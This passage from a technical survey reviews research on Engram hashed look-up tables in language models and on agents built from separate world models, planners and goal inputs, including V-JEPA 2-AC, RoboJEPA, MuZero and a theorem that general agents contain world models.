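The remaining tokens still form nearly 10 billion possible pairs, too many for each to have its own row. Engram instead uses a hash, a fixed formula that turns a pair into a row number. Suppose "milky" is token 5, "way" is token 9, and the table has 11 rows. The formula multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 7, which gives 15 and 63. It then compares these in binary and writes a 1 wherever the digits differ:

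001111 and 111111 → 110000, which is 48.

Dividing 48 by 11 leaves a remainder of 4, so "milky way" goes to row 4. The multipliers differ so that word order matters, and "way milky" goes to row 1.

Different phrases can map to the same row. If "prime" is token 2 and "minister" is token 4, "prime minister" also goes to row 4. Engram therefore looks up each pair in eight tables with different formulas. In a second table with 13 rows and multipliers 5 and 3, "milky way" goes to row 2 and "prime minister" to row 6. Eight more tables hold sequences of three tokens. Engram joins the 16 rows into one vector e_t, so two phrases that share a row in one table still get different vectors.

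The table returns the same vector whatever the rest of the text is about, so a gate controls how much of it enters the network. Two learned matrices turn e_t into a key k_t and a value v_t. With h_t for the network's current vector at that position and d for its length, Engram computes

α_t = σ(norm(h_t) · norm(k_t) / √d), and then h_t ← h_t + α_t v_t,

where norm rescales a vector to a standard size. If the text is about chocolate bars and the stored vector suits astronomy, α_t can fall towards zero. The original design also passes the gated values through a short convolution, but removing it raised the loss only slightly.

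The hash is a hard prior because training cannot change which rows a phrase uses, though it does determine what the rows contain and when the gate opens. Because the addresses are fixed, a computer can work out from the text alone which rows it will need, and fetch them from cheap ordinary memory while the graphics chip is still processing the previous layer. When Cheng and colleagues added a 100-billion-parameter table this way, a 4-billion-parameter model ran 1.9% slower and an 8-billion-parameter model ran 2.8% slower.

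### How large the table should be

Many large language models already store far more weights than they use on any one token. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many small fully connected networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Similarly, each token uses only a few rows of a look-up table. In a model of fixed size, a larger table leaves room for fewer experts.

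Cheng and colleagues varied how the inactive parameters were divided between experts and a look-up table, while holding constant the total parameters, the parameters used per token and the training compute. They tested models of 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters, with about a tenth active on each token. The loss followed a U-shaped curve, and at both sizes it was lowest when the table got 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters. In the larger model, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. Models with 60% of the inactive parameters in the table did about as well as those with experts alone. With larger shares they did worse, because a table cannot replace computation that depends on context.

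In another experiment, they kept a 3-billion-parameter model unchanged and enlarged the table, adding up to about 13 billion parameters. Each doubling of the number of rows reduced the loss by a similar amount, without increasing the computation per token.

### The comparison at 27 billion parameters

For their main test, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens, each with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active per token. One model had 72 routed experts per layer, while the other had 55 and used the parameters this freed for a look-up table of 5.7 billion parameters.

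| Type of task | Benchmark | Experts only | With Engram | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| Factual recall | PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| Broad knowledge | MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning | BBH | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| Science questions | ARC-Challenge | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| Reading comprehension | DROP | 55.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| Code | HumanEval | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
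| Mathematics | MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |

(The abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the scores themselves differ by 3.0.)

The Engram model scored higher on all 27 benchmarks. The individual gains are uncertain because they all come from a single pair of training runs, and Allen-Zhu found that the random seed alone can move such scores by a few points. Still, it is surprising that the gains on factual recall are among the smallest, since one would expect a table of phrases to help most there.

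The Engram model saves a modest amount of compute. It had the same loss after 46,000 training steps as the plain model had after 50,000, so the plain model needs about 1.09 times as much compute. The Engram model's advantage was much larger on long texts. Cheng and colleagues trained both models further in the same way on texts of up to 32,768 tokens, starting the Engram model from step 46,000 so that the two began with equal loss. On a test that asks for several facts hidden in a long text, the Engram model scored 97.0% and the plain model 84.2%. On a test of following chains of variable assignments, they scored 87.2% and 77.0%. Cheng and colleagues think the table frees attention from local phrases to handle the wider context. This is plausible, but they did not measure what the attention heads were doing.

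### Does the table free up layers?

Cheng and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs that the table does work the early layers would otherwise do. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's vectors, and found that the Engram model's early layers were closer to its final prediction than the plain model's were to its own. They then used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. At the last token of named entities, such as people's names, layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the plain model. They conclude that Engram is "functionally equivalent to increasing the model's effective depth".

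These measurements don't establish that the table frees later layers for harder work. A row for "Princess of" could simply contain the likely next words, which would bring an early layer closer to the final prediction without freeing any later layer. The similarity test also used named entities, where the table should help most, and similar vectors can come from different computations. A more direct test would be a task that needs many steps in sequence, such as following the chains of links that Allen-Zhu used to test Canon layers.

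Testing the table at different layers gave better evidence. In a 12-layer model, a single table worked best in layer 2, where it reduced the loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and it helped less in deeper layers. This fits the idea that the table replaces work that early layers do to assemble common word sequences. Layer 1 was slightly worse than layer 2, probably because the gate needs at least one round of attention to take in the context.

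### Removing the table from a trained model

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in their finished 27-billion-parameter model, its scores on factual benchmarks fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93%. On TriviaQA, its score fell from 50.7 to about 15, but the plain model, which never had a table, scored 48.8. The finished model therefore relies on the table for many facts, but the experts would evidently have stored most of them if it had been trained without one.

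DeepSeek has since put Engram into a released model. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's tables hold 196 billion parameters. vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists 552 billion for the rest, so the tables make up 26% of the total, close to the best share in the small experiments. DeepSeek dropped the short convolution because its gain did not justify the added complexity.

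Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), an outside group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tencent, tested this model in *Let the Gate Decide*. Setting its tables to zero lowered its score on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works, from 52.4 to 15.6. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong.

Removing a look-up table can greatly harm a trained model even when the table's contents hardly matter. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) added Engram to a model that generates images token by token. At matched parameter counts, every version with a table produced slightly worse images than the plain model. Switching off the table in a trained model ruined its images, but a model trained from the start with frozen random noise in the table did almost as well as one with a learned table. The image model had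 come to depend on the extra pathway much more than on the table's contents.

In DeepSeek's language model, the contents of the tables do matter. Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, which left the pathway in place but made the rows less precise. The model lost 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA's subjects and 1.5 on the most popular quarter. A larger loss on rarer facts is what one would expect if the rows store them.

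Chen and colleagues also found that the table contributes less for common word sequences than for rare ones. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". They also counted how often each row came up in a sample of 115 million tokens. Rows that came up more than 1,000 times accounted for 32% of the look-ups of token pairs in one layer, but only 3.8% of the importance, which they estimated by combining the gate with the size of the stored vector. The network apparently handles common phrases easily and uses the table mainly for rare names.

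### Attempts by other groups

The NanoGPT speedrun provided a small independent test in January 2026. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, added a hashed table of token pairs to the contest's model and estimated that it saved 5.1 seconds, about 5% of the record time. That is more than three times the saving from the Smear Module, which also uses only the previous token. The number of training steps fell by 9%, from 1,765 to 1,600, so the extra work in each step probably offset part of the gain.

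*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports a failed attempt to add hashed look-up tables to a language model. Vollmer trained the model, which had 10.2 billion parameters plus a further 1.8 billion in the tables, on 805 billion tokens. During training, the tables' gates closed almost completely, to average values between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the tables changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats, and Vollmer released the model without them.

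Vollmer suspects two causes. The model's first layers are Mamba-2 layers, whose short convolutions already combine neighbouring tokens before the table is used. Collisions between phrases may also have made the rows too noisy. The first explanation fits Allen-Zhu's findings on how much those convolutions contribute. The second is weaker, because Cheng's tables had a similar number of rows. The gate's formula may also be a cause. Cheng's gate compares the network's vector with a key computed from the retrieved rows, but Vollmer's compares it with a fixed learned vector, so Vollmer's gate can't judge whether the retrieved entry suits the context. In Cheng's ablations, the context-dependent gate was among the three parts whose removal hurt most. Vollmer also found that a naming error had caused the attention layers to train with the wrong optimiser throughout. The result shows that a hashed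 table doesn't automatically help, but the experiment is not a close replication of Engram.

In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), who did not design Engram, reproduced a small gain from it at 2.8 billion parameters. Averaged over nine benchmarks, a model with only experts scored 51.95 and one with Engram scored 52.43. At 0.92 billion parameters, the Engram model scored lower, with 45.03 against 45.62. That deficit comes entirely from BoolQ, a yes-or-no test on which both models scored close to chance, and without it Engram leads by about half a point at this size too.

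The paper's own method fills the table in advance. It takes the million most frequent sequences of each of three lengths, runs each one through a larger trained model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and stores the vector computed at the last token. The new model uses the vector for the longest stored sequence that matches the current text, or an ordinary Engram table when there is no match. Training adjusts how the new model uses the stored vectors but not the vectors themselves. This raised the average to 53.86 at 2.8 billion parameters, and building the table took only about three hours on one A100 GPU. The number of trainable parameters matches, but the comparison is still unequal because the stored vectors take up several times as much space as the model and come from a network that had its own long and expensive training. Taking vectors from the larger model's deeper layers could also make the new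 model worse.

Other released models use similar tables. Chen and colleagues describe one in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and *NGM* (2026) lists LongCat-Flash-Lite among models with learned look-up memory.

### What a person can read in the table

The table rows that Engram uses are unusually easy to locate, because anyone with the hash formulas can work out from the text alone which rows the model will use for "Princess of Wales". The gate shows how strongly the model uses them. Cheng and colleagues plotted the gates over sample sentences and found that they opened at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way". But their model computes eight gates for every token, and they plotted the ones that best followed such patterns, noting that not every gate was interpretable.

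Each row is an unlabeled list of numbers and, because of hashing, serves many unrelated phrases. Memory Grafting avoids this sharing by giving each stored sequence its own entry, but the entry is still a vector from inside another network. Some later designs also lack a readable address. *Lngram* (2026), for example, computes the address from the network's internal vectors instead of from the text.

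Knowing which row was looked up also isn't enough to predict its effect. Chen and colleagues measured the gates in one layer of DeepSeek's model for the row that stores "a good". The sum of their squares was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". Later layers then process what the gates let through, and these layers are as hard to interpret as those of any other transformer.

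A stronger test would be to change the rows for one name and check whether the model's answers about that person change while its other answers stay the same. Cheng and colleagues did not try this. The edit could also affect other phrases that share those rows. The experts may also store some of the same facts, in which case the edit would be incomplete, like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

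## Agents built from a world model, a planner and a goal input

The proposal for a separate world model, planner and goal input reorganises the whole system, whereas Engram changes one function inside a language model. Several groups have built agents that come close to this design. Some control robot arms towards a goal that a person supplies as a photograph. Others learn games by trial and error, and researchers have examined their components to find out how much the planner contributes.

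### LeCun's design

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, set out the best-known version of the proposal in 2022. His argument began with efficiency. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while driving systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and still drive less reliably. LeCun attributes the difference to the background knowledge that people have of how the world works. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an agent with six modules:

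- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts what would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The cost module turns a state into a single number, the agent's "discomfort".
- The actor proposes series of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- Short-term memory stores current and predicted states with their costs.
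- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.

Because every module is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the final cost. It can therefore improve a plan by gradient descent, just as training improves weights.

The cost module serves as the goal input. It has two parts, an intrinsic cost that engineers hard-wire and training cannot change, and a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Changing the goal should change nothing else, but the design does not quite meet this condition, because the configurator sets a new task by adjusting perception, the world model and the actor as well as the cost, possibly by altering their parameters. The critic is also an ordinary trained network, so it can misjudge which situations lead to a high cost later. Meta AI left open how to train the configurator and the critic.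 The design also does not explain how to write an objective that captures what people want, which is a separate and unsolved problem.

LeCun wants the world model to make its predictions in an abstract representation. A driver has to anticipate what other cars will do, but not how each leaf beside the road will move, and a model that predicts every pixel uses much of its capacity on details like the leaves. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns the present and the future into two vectors, and a predictor learns to compute the second from the first. The encoder can then leave out whatever is too hard to predict. But it could also leave out everything by giving every image the same vector, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs aims to prevent it.

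### How V-JEPA 2-AC chooses an action

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a robot controller with this design at Meta. They first trained an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and trained the network to predict the representations of those patches. To prevent collapse, where the encoder produces the same representation for every input, they computed the target representations with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

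They then froze the encoder E and trained a predictor P with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. This came from DROID, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failures as well as successes, and training used no rewards or task descriptions. An action is a list of seven numbers: the change in the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open. With x_k for the image at step k, s_k for the state of the arm and a_k for the action, the main loss is the average of

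‖P(images, arm states and actions up to step k) − E(x_(k+1))‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. A second term trains the predictor on its own output, two steps ahead.

The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, gets its goal as a photograph x_g of the finished task. It encodes the current image as z and the goal image as z_g, and looks for the actions that minimise

‖P(a_1, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁.

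The planner searches using the cross-entropy method. It draws 800 candidate actions at random, predicts the result of each, and measures how far each result lies from the goal. It keeps the best candidates, draws the next 800 from a narrower distribution around them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, takes a new photograph, and starts again.

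Replanning after every action lets the system tolerate errors in the model. In one test, the correct movement was about 10 centimetres, but the candidate with the lowest predicted distance moved only about 5. The arm undershoots but corrects at the next step, and it ended within 4 centimetres of its target in all three reaching tasks.

### Success rates and planning time

Assran and colleagues tested the arm in two labs that do not appear in DROID. They compared their system with Octo, a policy that maps the current image and a goal image directly to actions, and with Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted as the world model for the same kind of planner. The table gives the results from the second lab, the only one where they tested all three systems. Each percentage comes from ten trials.

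| Task | Octo | Cosmos with planner | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 10% | not given | 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | not given | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took 4 minutes on the same graphics card. V-JEPA 2-AC also evaluated ten times as many candidates, so it spent about 2 milliseconds on each, compared with 0.3 seconds for Cosmos. Predicting representations is therefore much faster than generating video, which supports that part of LeCun's design. But V-JEPA 2-AC is still slow compared with a policy like Octo, which doesn't search.

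The lead over Octo is weaker evidence that a planner helps. Octo had trained on more than a million robot trajectories before the team fine-tuned it on all of DROID, while V-JEPA 2-AC used only 23,000. But V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder was also trained on a million hours of video, which may be why the model needed so little robot data. A matched comparison would require training an ordinary policy on top of the same encoder with the same 62 hours of robot data.

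People also did part of the planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, the team supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the system worked towards them in that order for 4, 10 and 4 steps. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that planning over longer periods is hard, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, since the model has to infer from the image which direction each action will move the arm.

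The photograph works as a goal input, since the same weights served every task and only the image changed. But a photograph specifies the entire scene, including the position of the arm, and can't express a condition such as "without touching the glass". The formula compares only the final predicted state with the goal, so it doesn't account for anything that happens on the way.

Distance in the representation can also be a poor measure of progress. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) finds that it gives weak guidance when the arm is far from its goal. Computing the distance from real camera images instead of predictions does not remove this weakness, so a better world model alone would not fix it. The way the system scores outcomes, which is part of the goal input, also needs improvement.

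### Smaller and larger successors

V-JEPA 2-AC relies on an encoder that was expensive to train. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a small encoder and predictor together from the start, with 15 million parameters in total, on a single graphics card in a few hours. They prevent collapse with a penalty. The loss is

‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖² + λ SIGReg(Z),

where ẑ is the predicted vector, z is the encoded one, and Z collects the vectors from a batch of images. SIGReg projects these vectors onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a bell curve. Identical vectors fail the test, so the encoder has to keep images apart. An earlier method that also trained everything together needed a loss with seven terms.

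LeWorldModel turns each image into one vector of 192 numbers, so it can plan in less than a second. It plans up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM, an earlier planner that uses a large frozen image encoder. LeWorldModel beat DINO-WM at pushing a block across a table and at moving a two-jointed arm, and did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. It did worst on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that this world has too little variety to fit the bell curve that the penalty requires. This kind of structure can therefore take little compute, but the small model's plans still cover only short periods.

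In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) report much better results from separating the parts less strictly. Their network has about 17 million parameters and learns a world model and a policy together, with a shared encoder. To plan, the policy proposes several courses of action, the world model predicts their results, and gradient descent adjusts the actions to bring those results closer to the goal. Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time and LeWorldModel 50.9%. When the goal lay 100 steps away, LeWAM averaged 46.2% over four of the tasks and LeWorldModel 10.9%. LeWAM also planned 32 times as fast, because its search starts from the policy's proposals instead of random ones.

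The two systems also use different encoders, and LeWAM's policy receives the number of steps left until the goal, so the policy may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result weakens the case for strict separation. LeWAM uses the goal both as an input to the policy and as the planner's target. If a person supplied a kind of goal that the policy had never trained on, the world model could still correct the policy's proposals, but the search would start from worse ones.

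Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, went in the other direction and enlarged the predictor. They trained models from 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 data sets from 12 kinds of robot, all on top of the same frozen encoder. Prediction error fell with training compute C approximately as

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C),

where E is the error that remains however much compute they add. They fitted this curve to the best models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models to within about 0.001. The fitted E is close to the errors the largest models already reach, so this recipe has nearly run out of room on the current data.

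In simulation, the models could move the gripper to a position after about 10^20 arithmetic operations and do so while holding an object after 3 × 10^20. Getting around an obstacle took 10^21, and pushing an object towards a target took 10^22. The last two skills also required a change in training. When the models were trained to predict only two steps ahead, small models often beat large ones at the obstacle task. Scale reliably improved performance only when the final phase of training included ten-step predictions.

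Zholus and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, using a single photograph of the final state as the goal. For comparison, they ran two policies from the company Physical Intelligence, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, which take camera images and a written instruction and output actions without a separate planner.

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
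| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The planner-based models did better on the two simpler tasks, but the direct policies did better on pick-and-place, the hardest task and the one most like ordinary work. Zholus and colleagues warn that the systems are not directly comparable, because they received their goals in different forms and the π models had extra training on DROID. They suspect that the π models failed at lifting because DROID's instructions rarely contain words such as "lift". If so, the models' low lifting scores reflect difficulty understanding the instruction more than difficulty with the movement.

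RoboJEPA's 27% is also well below the 50% to 80% that V-JEPA 2-AC achieved on pick-and-place in its two labs, although RoboJEPA's predictor is more than 25 times as large. The objects and set-ups differed, and people gave V-JEPA 2-AC three photographs but RoboJEPA only one. Choosing the intermediate steps is still a large part of the problem. Planning is also slow, taking the largest model several seconds even on multiple graphics chips.

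### What planning adds in reinforcement learning

The robots in these tests learned from recordings. In reinforcement learning, agents collect their own experience by trial and error, which often takes more resources than any other part of training. A world model might reduce how much experience they need.

MuZero is the standard example of an agent that plans with a model it has learned. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020). It has three learned functions:

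s_0 = h(observations), (r_k, s_k) = g(s_(k−1), a_k), (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k).

In MuZero, the function h turns what the agent has observed into an internal state. The world model g takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the immediate reward r. The function f takes a state and returns p, a probability for each possible next action, and v, an estimate of the total reward to come. At every move, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures, mostly exploring branches where p and v are high. Training then raises p for the actions that ranked highest in the search, and each improvement in p improves the next search. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though its search had no access to the rules of each game, which AlphaZero's search could use.

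*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents DreamerV3, an agent that uses its world model to train a policy and does not plan when it acts. The agent learns to predict images and rewards, then trains the policy on sequences that the world model generates. Maes and colleagues point out that an agent of this kind executes its policy directly and no longer needs the world model after training. With a single set of training settings, DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks, and it was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a staged curriculum. Larger versions scored higher and needed less experience.

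In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested what planning contributes to MuZero in control tasks, Atari games and Go on a small board. They switched its search on or off separately for computing the targets that the policy learns from, choosing actions while gathering experience, and choosing actions in the final test. Planning helped mostly during learning, because it gave the policy better targets and led the agent to more useful experience. Searching during the final test added comparatively little. Simple, shallow searches worked as well as elaborate ones except on the hardest reasoning tasks, and planning alone was not enough to make the agent cope well with new situations.

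This matters for the proposal because the goal slot relies on the agent planning when it acts. If search mainly serves to train a policy, the goal is stored in the policy's weights, and changing it requires retraining the policy.

MR.Q removes planning altogether, so it never simulates a future or searches. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues introduced it in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its encoder is trained to produce a representation from which a linear function can predict the next representation and the reward. A separate network uses the representation to estimate the value of each action. With the same settings across several standard benchmarks, MR.Q was competitive with DreamerV3 and other agents that use world models, and it ran faster. DreamerV3 did better on Atari, but with a much larger network.

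The result suggests that much of the efficiency comes from learning to predict, which gives the network far more feedback per step than an occasional reward does. MR.Q gains this efficiency by adding prediction as an extra term in the loss, like the penalty λR(θ) in constrained search. The finished agent doesn't consult a prediction module, so it lacks the part that a person might want to inspect or redirect.

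### Reading a learned world model

MuZero also shows that a part can serve as a world model without describing the world. Its training never requires the internal state s_k to match a real situation, only that the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities be right, so the state may omit anything that doesn't affect them. In the notation of the full proposal, training has shaped M around one particular U, which is one of the conditions under which a goal slot fails.

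*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's model predicts the value of following policies other than the agent's own. The model's accuracy fell as those policies became less like the ones it had trained on, which limited how much planning could further improve the agent. MuZero still performs well because its search favours actions to which its policy already gives high probability, and the model is most accurate for those actions. The study did not give the agent a new goal, but its results suggest that doing so would work badly, because a new goal would tend to call for unfamiliar actions, for which the model's predictions are worst.

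In *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues turned MuZero's internal states back into pictures of the game. To do this, they added two terms to the training objective, one that rewards reconstructing the observation and one that keeps predicted states consistent with encoded ones, so the agent they studied differed slightly from the original MuZero. The pictures were better for board games than for Atari games, and became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted. Planning could still compensate for many of these errors.

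A world model that trains without a reward is easier to interpret, at least in small worlds. Maes and colleagues trained probes on LeWorldModel's 192-number representation in the block-pushing task. With a linear probe, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.974 for the agent's position, 0.986 for the block's position and 0.902 for the block's angle. Probes on DINO-WM's much larger encoder did slightly better on all three. A decoder could redraw the whole scene from the 192 numbers, though LeWorldModel's training did not include reconstruction. When the researchers made an object jump to a random place, the model's prediction error rose sharply. A sudden change of colour had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

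Dividing the agent into parts helps show whether it uses this information, because LeWorldModel's planner gets information about the scene only through these vectors. If the block's position affects the vector, it also affects the score of every plan. How much it affects the score compared with everything else in the vector is still unknown. The probes also find only quantities that people thought to measure, and there are few of these in a scene with one block on a flat table.

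Pictures from a larger world model should be interpreted more cautiously. Zholus and colleagues trained a decoder that turns RoboJEPA's output into video, so a person can watch what the model predicts before the robot moves. In these videos, small models blur the moment when the gripper touches an object, while larger ones preserve it. But the decoder produces four video frames for every one RoboJEPA predicts, so it has to make up the other three. A plausible detail in the video may therefore come from the decoder and have no effect on the plan.

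It is also unclear which kind of training makes a world model most useful. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a probing study in which information relevant to actions came from training on prediction rather than on image reconstruction. But when Hafner and colleagues removed parts of DreamerV3's loss, they found that its performance depended mainly on reconstruction. Both findings may be correct, since a probe measures what information a model has learned and an ablation measures how performance changes when a part is removed.

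### Does every general agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that sufficiently general agents must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this refutes Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal copy.

Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent can reach every state from every other, it always has at least two actions, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to s′ after action a never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then press the switch", or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal of this kind with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ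 is its failure rate. Then anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pushing a stuck door opens it 20% of the time, and the researcher wants to find this number without touching the door. They give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways: push the door 100 times and open it at most k times, or push it 100 times and open it more than k times. The agent's first action must show which option it has chosen. If k is 10, a competent agent chooses "more than k", and if k is 30, it chooses "at most k". Its choice switches when k is near 20, and dividing that value by 100 gives the 20%. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two options are about equally likely to succeed, which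 makes the switching point less precise, so the error grows with δ.

For the door, the formula gives an error of at most 0.06 when the agent always does as well as possible and n is 101. With a failure rate of one half, this limit rises only to 0.08. But for a rare event with a probability of 0.001, the limit for the same perfect agent is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be quite general and still be badly wrong about how likely rare events are.

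Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A second theorem shows that an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The main theorem does not apply to MuZero for a different reason: MuZero pursues a single reward and never has to accept other goals.

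Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent can't be built without learning a world model, and that this favours building one in explicitly. The first conclusion follows from their theorem, under its assumptions, but the second doesn't. If training for generality produces the knowledge anyway, an engineer could equally decide not to build a separate component for it. The theorem establishes only that the policy determines the transition probabilities. It doesn't locate them in the network or imply that the agent uses them to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out. Their method uses only the agent's behaviour, so it may help people extract a model from an opaque agent. However, it requires a series of queries about every transition, which is practical with 20 states but infeasible with all the possible arrangements of a kitchen.

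### The case for engineering the parts

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, two roboticists at MIT, offer a direct argument for building the division in. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, define the task as finding a policy π that maximises

Σ_w V(π, w) P(w),

where w is a possible world, P(w) is how likely the robot is to meet it, and V(π, w) is how well the robot does there. A world includes the robot's surroundings, its objective and the laws of motion. At one extreme, people write the policy by hand. At the other, they simulate the full range of worlds and leave everything to a general learning algorithm, as Sutton recommends.

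They argue that the second approach struggles with the number of possible combinations. A robot that puts away a box of sugar may first have to move a chair from the pantry door and rearrange a shelf, and it can't see the shelf until the door is open. A plain policy has to be trained in advance for every combination of objects, obstacles and hidden facts, while a planner can work out what to do when the situation arises.

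Modules should also reduce the amount of training data needed. Suppose a robot's decision depends on ten yes-or-no facts. A table that treats them together has 2^10 = 1,024 cases to learn, while ten modules that handle one fact each have 20 in total. This reduction is possible only if the facts can be handled separately, and Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez admit that tasks involving many objects tend not to separate neatly. Neural networks also generalise between similar cases, so a plain policy doesn't have to be trained on all 1,024.

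On interpretability, they argue that a module with a clear job, such as detecting teacups or checking for collisions, is meaningful on its own, unlike an individual neuron in a large network. Engineers can then add or replace a module without damaging what the robot has already learned. The robot has to do more computation when it acts, but it can reduce this by storing the solutions to common problems. Storing solutions makes the system more like a policy, as it did in LeWAM.

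Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez concede that learned policies substantially outperform more heavily engineered ones at walking and at dexterous handling of objects, but they question whether the same methods can extend to a general household robot without more structure. The robot results so far support a modest amount of engineering. RoboJEPA has a built-in division between prediction, search and goal, but its models learned grasping, handling obstacles and pushing through training. Grasping was the easiest to learn and pushing the hardest, and each further skill took far more compute. Networks can even learn to plan without a built-in planner, as researchers have found in the puzzle game Sokoban.

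RoboJEPA's scaling curve alone does not show whether dividing an agent into a world model, a planner and a goal input saves anything. That would require a matching curve for a direct policy trained on the same 23 data sets and given the same goal photographs.

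## The planner found inside a Sokoban network

MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC have planners by design. Training can also produce a planner that nobody designed, and researchers who understood it could try to build it into the next network or give it a new goal. Both depend on how cleanly the planner and its goal separate from the rest of the network. The most detailed evidence comes from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

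### A network trained without a planner

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. That single push can make the level impossible to solve, long before the player reaches the end.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained an agent to play Sokoban with ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving it the rules, a search procedure or a separate world model. The network receives a picture of the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. Its architecture is called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). An LSTM is a network that carries a memory from one time step to the next and uses learned gates to control what it keeps. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid and updates it with convolutions.

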